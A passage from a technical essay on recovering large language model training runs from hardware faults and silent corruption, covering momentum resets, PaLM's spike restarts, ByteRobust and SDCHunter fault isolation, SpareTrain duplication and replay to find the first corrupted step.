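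A successful repeat also doesn't prove the machine is sound. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. It is safer to repeat the step on a different GPU and remove the suspect one for testing.

Dropping one worker's contribution loses little data when there are many workers. Dropping one of 1,000 contributions, for example, makes the batch 0.1% smaller. But the software needs the separate contributions to do this, and all-reduce doesn't return them.

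Subtracting a bad contribution after the optimiser has used the average doesn't restore the run, because Adam's update isn't a simple sum and later gradients are computed from the wrong weights. DiLoCo's outer momentum is a partial exception because it does add contributions up. An operator who kept a copy of the bad contribution can subtract what remains of it from the momentum buffer. With a momentum of 0.9, doing this right after the bad round prevents about 80% of the movement the error would otherwise cause. The other 20% or so has already happened.

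### Resetting momentum

Huang and colleagues proposed momentum resets in *SPAM* (2025) as a remedy for gradient spikes. A reset returns Adam's running averages to zero, so they no longer carry a spike into later steps.

In the earlier calculation, with $\beta_2=0.999$, a gradient 1,000 times its usual size moves a weight by 32 learning rates in total, but only 3.2 of those come in the poisoned step itself. A reset straight after that step would prevent the rest, but ten steps later about two thirds of the movement has already happened. The second average recovers much more slowly, so even a late reset would avoid most of the 5,600 steps of progress the weight would otherwise lose.

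Resetting the optimiser's averages takes almost no computing time, but it also erases useful history. If a weight's gradients are mostly noise, averaging normally keeps Adam's steps to about 0.23 times the learning rate. After a full reset, the first step equals the learning rate, and a single noisy gradient determines its direction. If the software clears the averages but doesn't restart Adam's correction for averages that start at zero, that step is 3.2 times the learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually after the reset would limit the disturbance.

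It is unclear how well this works against faulty hardware. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that a fault can corrupt the gradients of many weights at once and trigger many resets. A reset also does not correct weights that have already changed.

### Restarting before a spike and skipping batches

*PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), a report on a Google language model with 540 billion weights, describes the best-known restart procedure. The loss spiked about 20 times during training despite gradient clipping. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data read just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at the same point.

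The team then tested whether the data alone caused the spikes. They took batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike occurred. They concluded that spikes occur only with a particular combination of data and model state.

A restart that skips batches changes several things at once, so its success doesn't identify the cause. If a temporary hardware fault caused the spike, restarting without skipping any batches would also have worked. To narrow down the cause, an operator can replay the same batches from the same checkpoint, first on the same machines and then on others. A spike that returns at the same step on different machines points to the data, the software or the model state. If the software is deterministic, a spike that appears in some replays but not others suggests faulty hardware.

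Engineers still use these methods. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* lists skipping problematic batches and changing training settings among the responses to loss spikes. The *K2-Horizon* restarts described earlier suggest that restarting from an older checkpoint can get a run past a spike, though new ones may follow. Skipping batches sometimes only delays the next spike, as happened in the experiments with rounding errors in the output layer.

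### Finding and removing the faulty machine

Restarting with the defective GPU still in place only postpones the next error. Finding that GPU often takes longer than redoing the lost steps.

When the loss becomes NaN, ByteRobust stops training and tries a series of measures:

1. It runs hardware and network tests, then has every machine compute the same training step, and removes any machine that fails.
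2. If all machines pass, it assumes a passing fault and restarts the job.
3. If the failure returns, it undoes recent changes to the training code and tries again.
4. If that fails too, it replays the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one.

The last measure needs only two rounds. Number 24 machines from 0 to 23 and suppose machine 13 is faulty. In the first round, each group of four consecutive machines replays the job, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, each group contains every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups.

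This method works only if the fault appears in both rounds. If each replay has a 50% chance of triggering it, the method succeeds only a quarter of the time. ByteDance rarely needed it. In 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, it resolved 1.2% of failures, while removing machines flagged by routine checks resolved 33% and a plain restart resolved 23%. Those figures cover all kinds of failure, including ordinary crashes. A restart that seems to work is much weaker evidence that the problem has gone after silent corruption than after a crash.

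ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average, and at most two hours, to resolve NaN failures, compared with about a minute and a half for common GPU software errors. Over three months, a job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. That figure is less reassuring for silent corruption, because time spent training a damaged model counts as productive if nobody notices the damage.

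SDCHunter, the replay system of Zheng and colleagues, shortens the interruption by separating recovery from diagnosis. It splits the job across two sets of machines that process identical data, and compares fingerprints of the results wherever one stage passes them to the next. Once the fingerprints differ, engineers remove the affected group, resume training, and then look for the faulty GPU among the removed machines. Zheng and colleagues report that training resumes within an hour of isolating the faulty part and that the system has dealt with 40 incidents.

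They also estimated the cost of handling faults by ordinary software replay, as a share of the computation for a full training run:

| Steps expected before a fault shows in the loss | Repeating lost training | Finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 29% |

Finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps would take nearly three times the computation of the whole run. An operator may then do better to replace a larger group of machines than to search for the faulty one.

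Removing a participant from an open run is simpler, because submissions carry an account name. The operator can ban the account and drop its later contributions, but an attacker may return under another name.

### Computing everything twice

Duplicating computations avoids most of these repairs by catching errors before they contaminate a checkpoint. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found ways to do this with much less than double the resources.

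Many training programs compute intermediate results a second time for the backward pass, and SpareTrain, like the AEGIS detector, checks the two copies against each other. It repeats most other operations while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other machines. If there isn't enough memory to postpone an operation, SpareTrain repeats it immediately.

In tests on up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, full duplication with SpareTrain made training take 3% to 14% longer than it did without protection. SpareTrain was only 12% to 35% faster than Park and colleagues' plain version of duplication. They describe plain duplication as doubling the computation, but it cannot have halved the training speed, presumably because it didn't also double the time that GPUs spend communicating and waiting.

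Suppose a job on 10,000 GPUs has one hardware incident every eight days, the rate that Lei and colleagues found. Over eight days, duplication with an overhead of 3% to 14% uses the equivalent of 6 to 27 hours. Losing 1,400 ten-second steps wastes about four hours, and an average NaN diagnosis takes just over one more. By this rough estimate, returning to a checkpoint takes slightly less time than even the lowest overhead, provided that someone notices the corruption. A stronger reason for duplication is that it can catch errors that would otherwise stay in the finished model.

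Like any repeated computation, duplication can still miss permanent defects and bad data.

### When the first corrupted step is unknown

A checkpoint is useful only if the operator knows, or can safely assume, that it was saved before the corruption began. The operator can't tell this from the alarm alone. Zheng and colleagues found that wrong values appeared in the calculations well before the loss changed, and a defective GPU usually fails more often over time, so the error that triggers the alarm may have followed many smaller ones. Faults in queries and keys are especially hard to date because they hardly disturb the loss when they occur.

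After Lei and colleagues' detector AEGIS confirms an error, the run returns to the previous checkpoint. This is a good response when the detector catches the fault promptly, but it can't repair damage from errors the detector missed weeks earlier.

In a deterministic run, the operator can look for the first error by replaying old intervals on healthy machines. If the replay from step 5,000 to step 5,500 gives exactly the checkpoint saved at step 5,500, no new error occurred in that interval. The operator can't save time by testing only a few intervals, because an interval that starts from a contaminated checkpoint also replays exactly if no new error occurred in it. The operator therefore has to replay every interval from the last trusted checkpoint until one fails to match, and then retrain from there. Together, the replay and retraining take as much computation as retraining everything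 since the trusted checkpoint.

Even this is impossible if the old checkpoints are gone or the run wasn't deterministic. The operator can then remove the cause and continue from the present weights. Clean training may gradually correct the weights, but probably won't if the model has settled in a worse minimum or has units that no longer receive any gradient.
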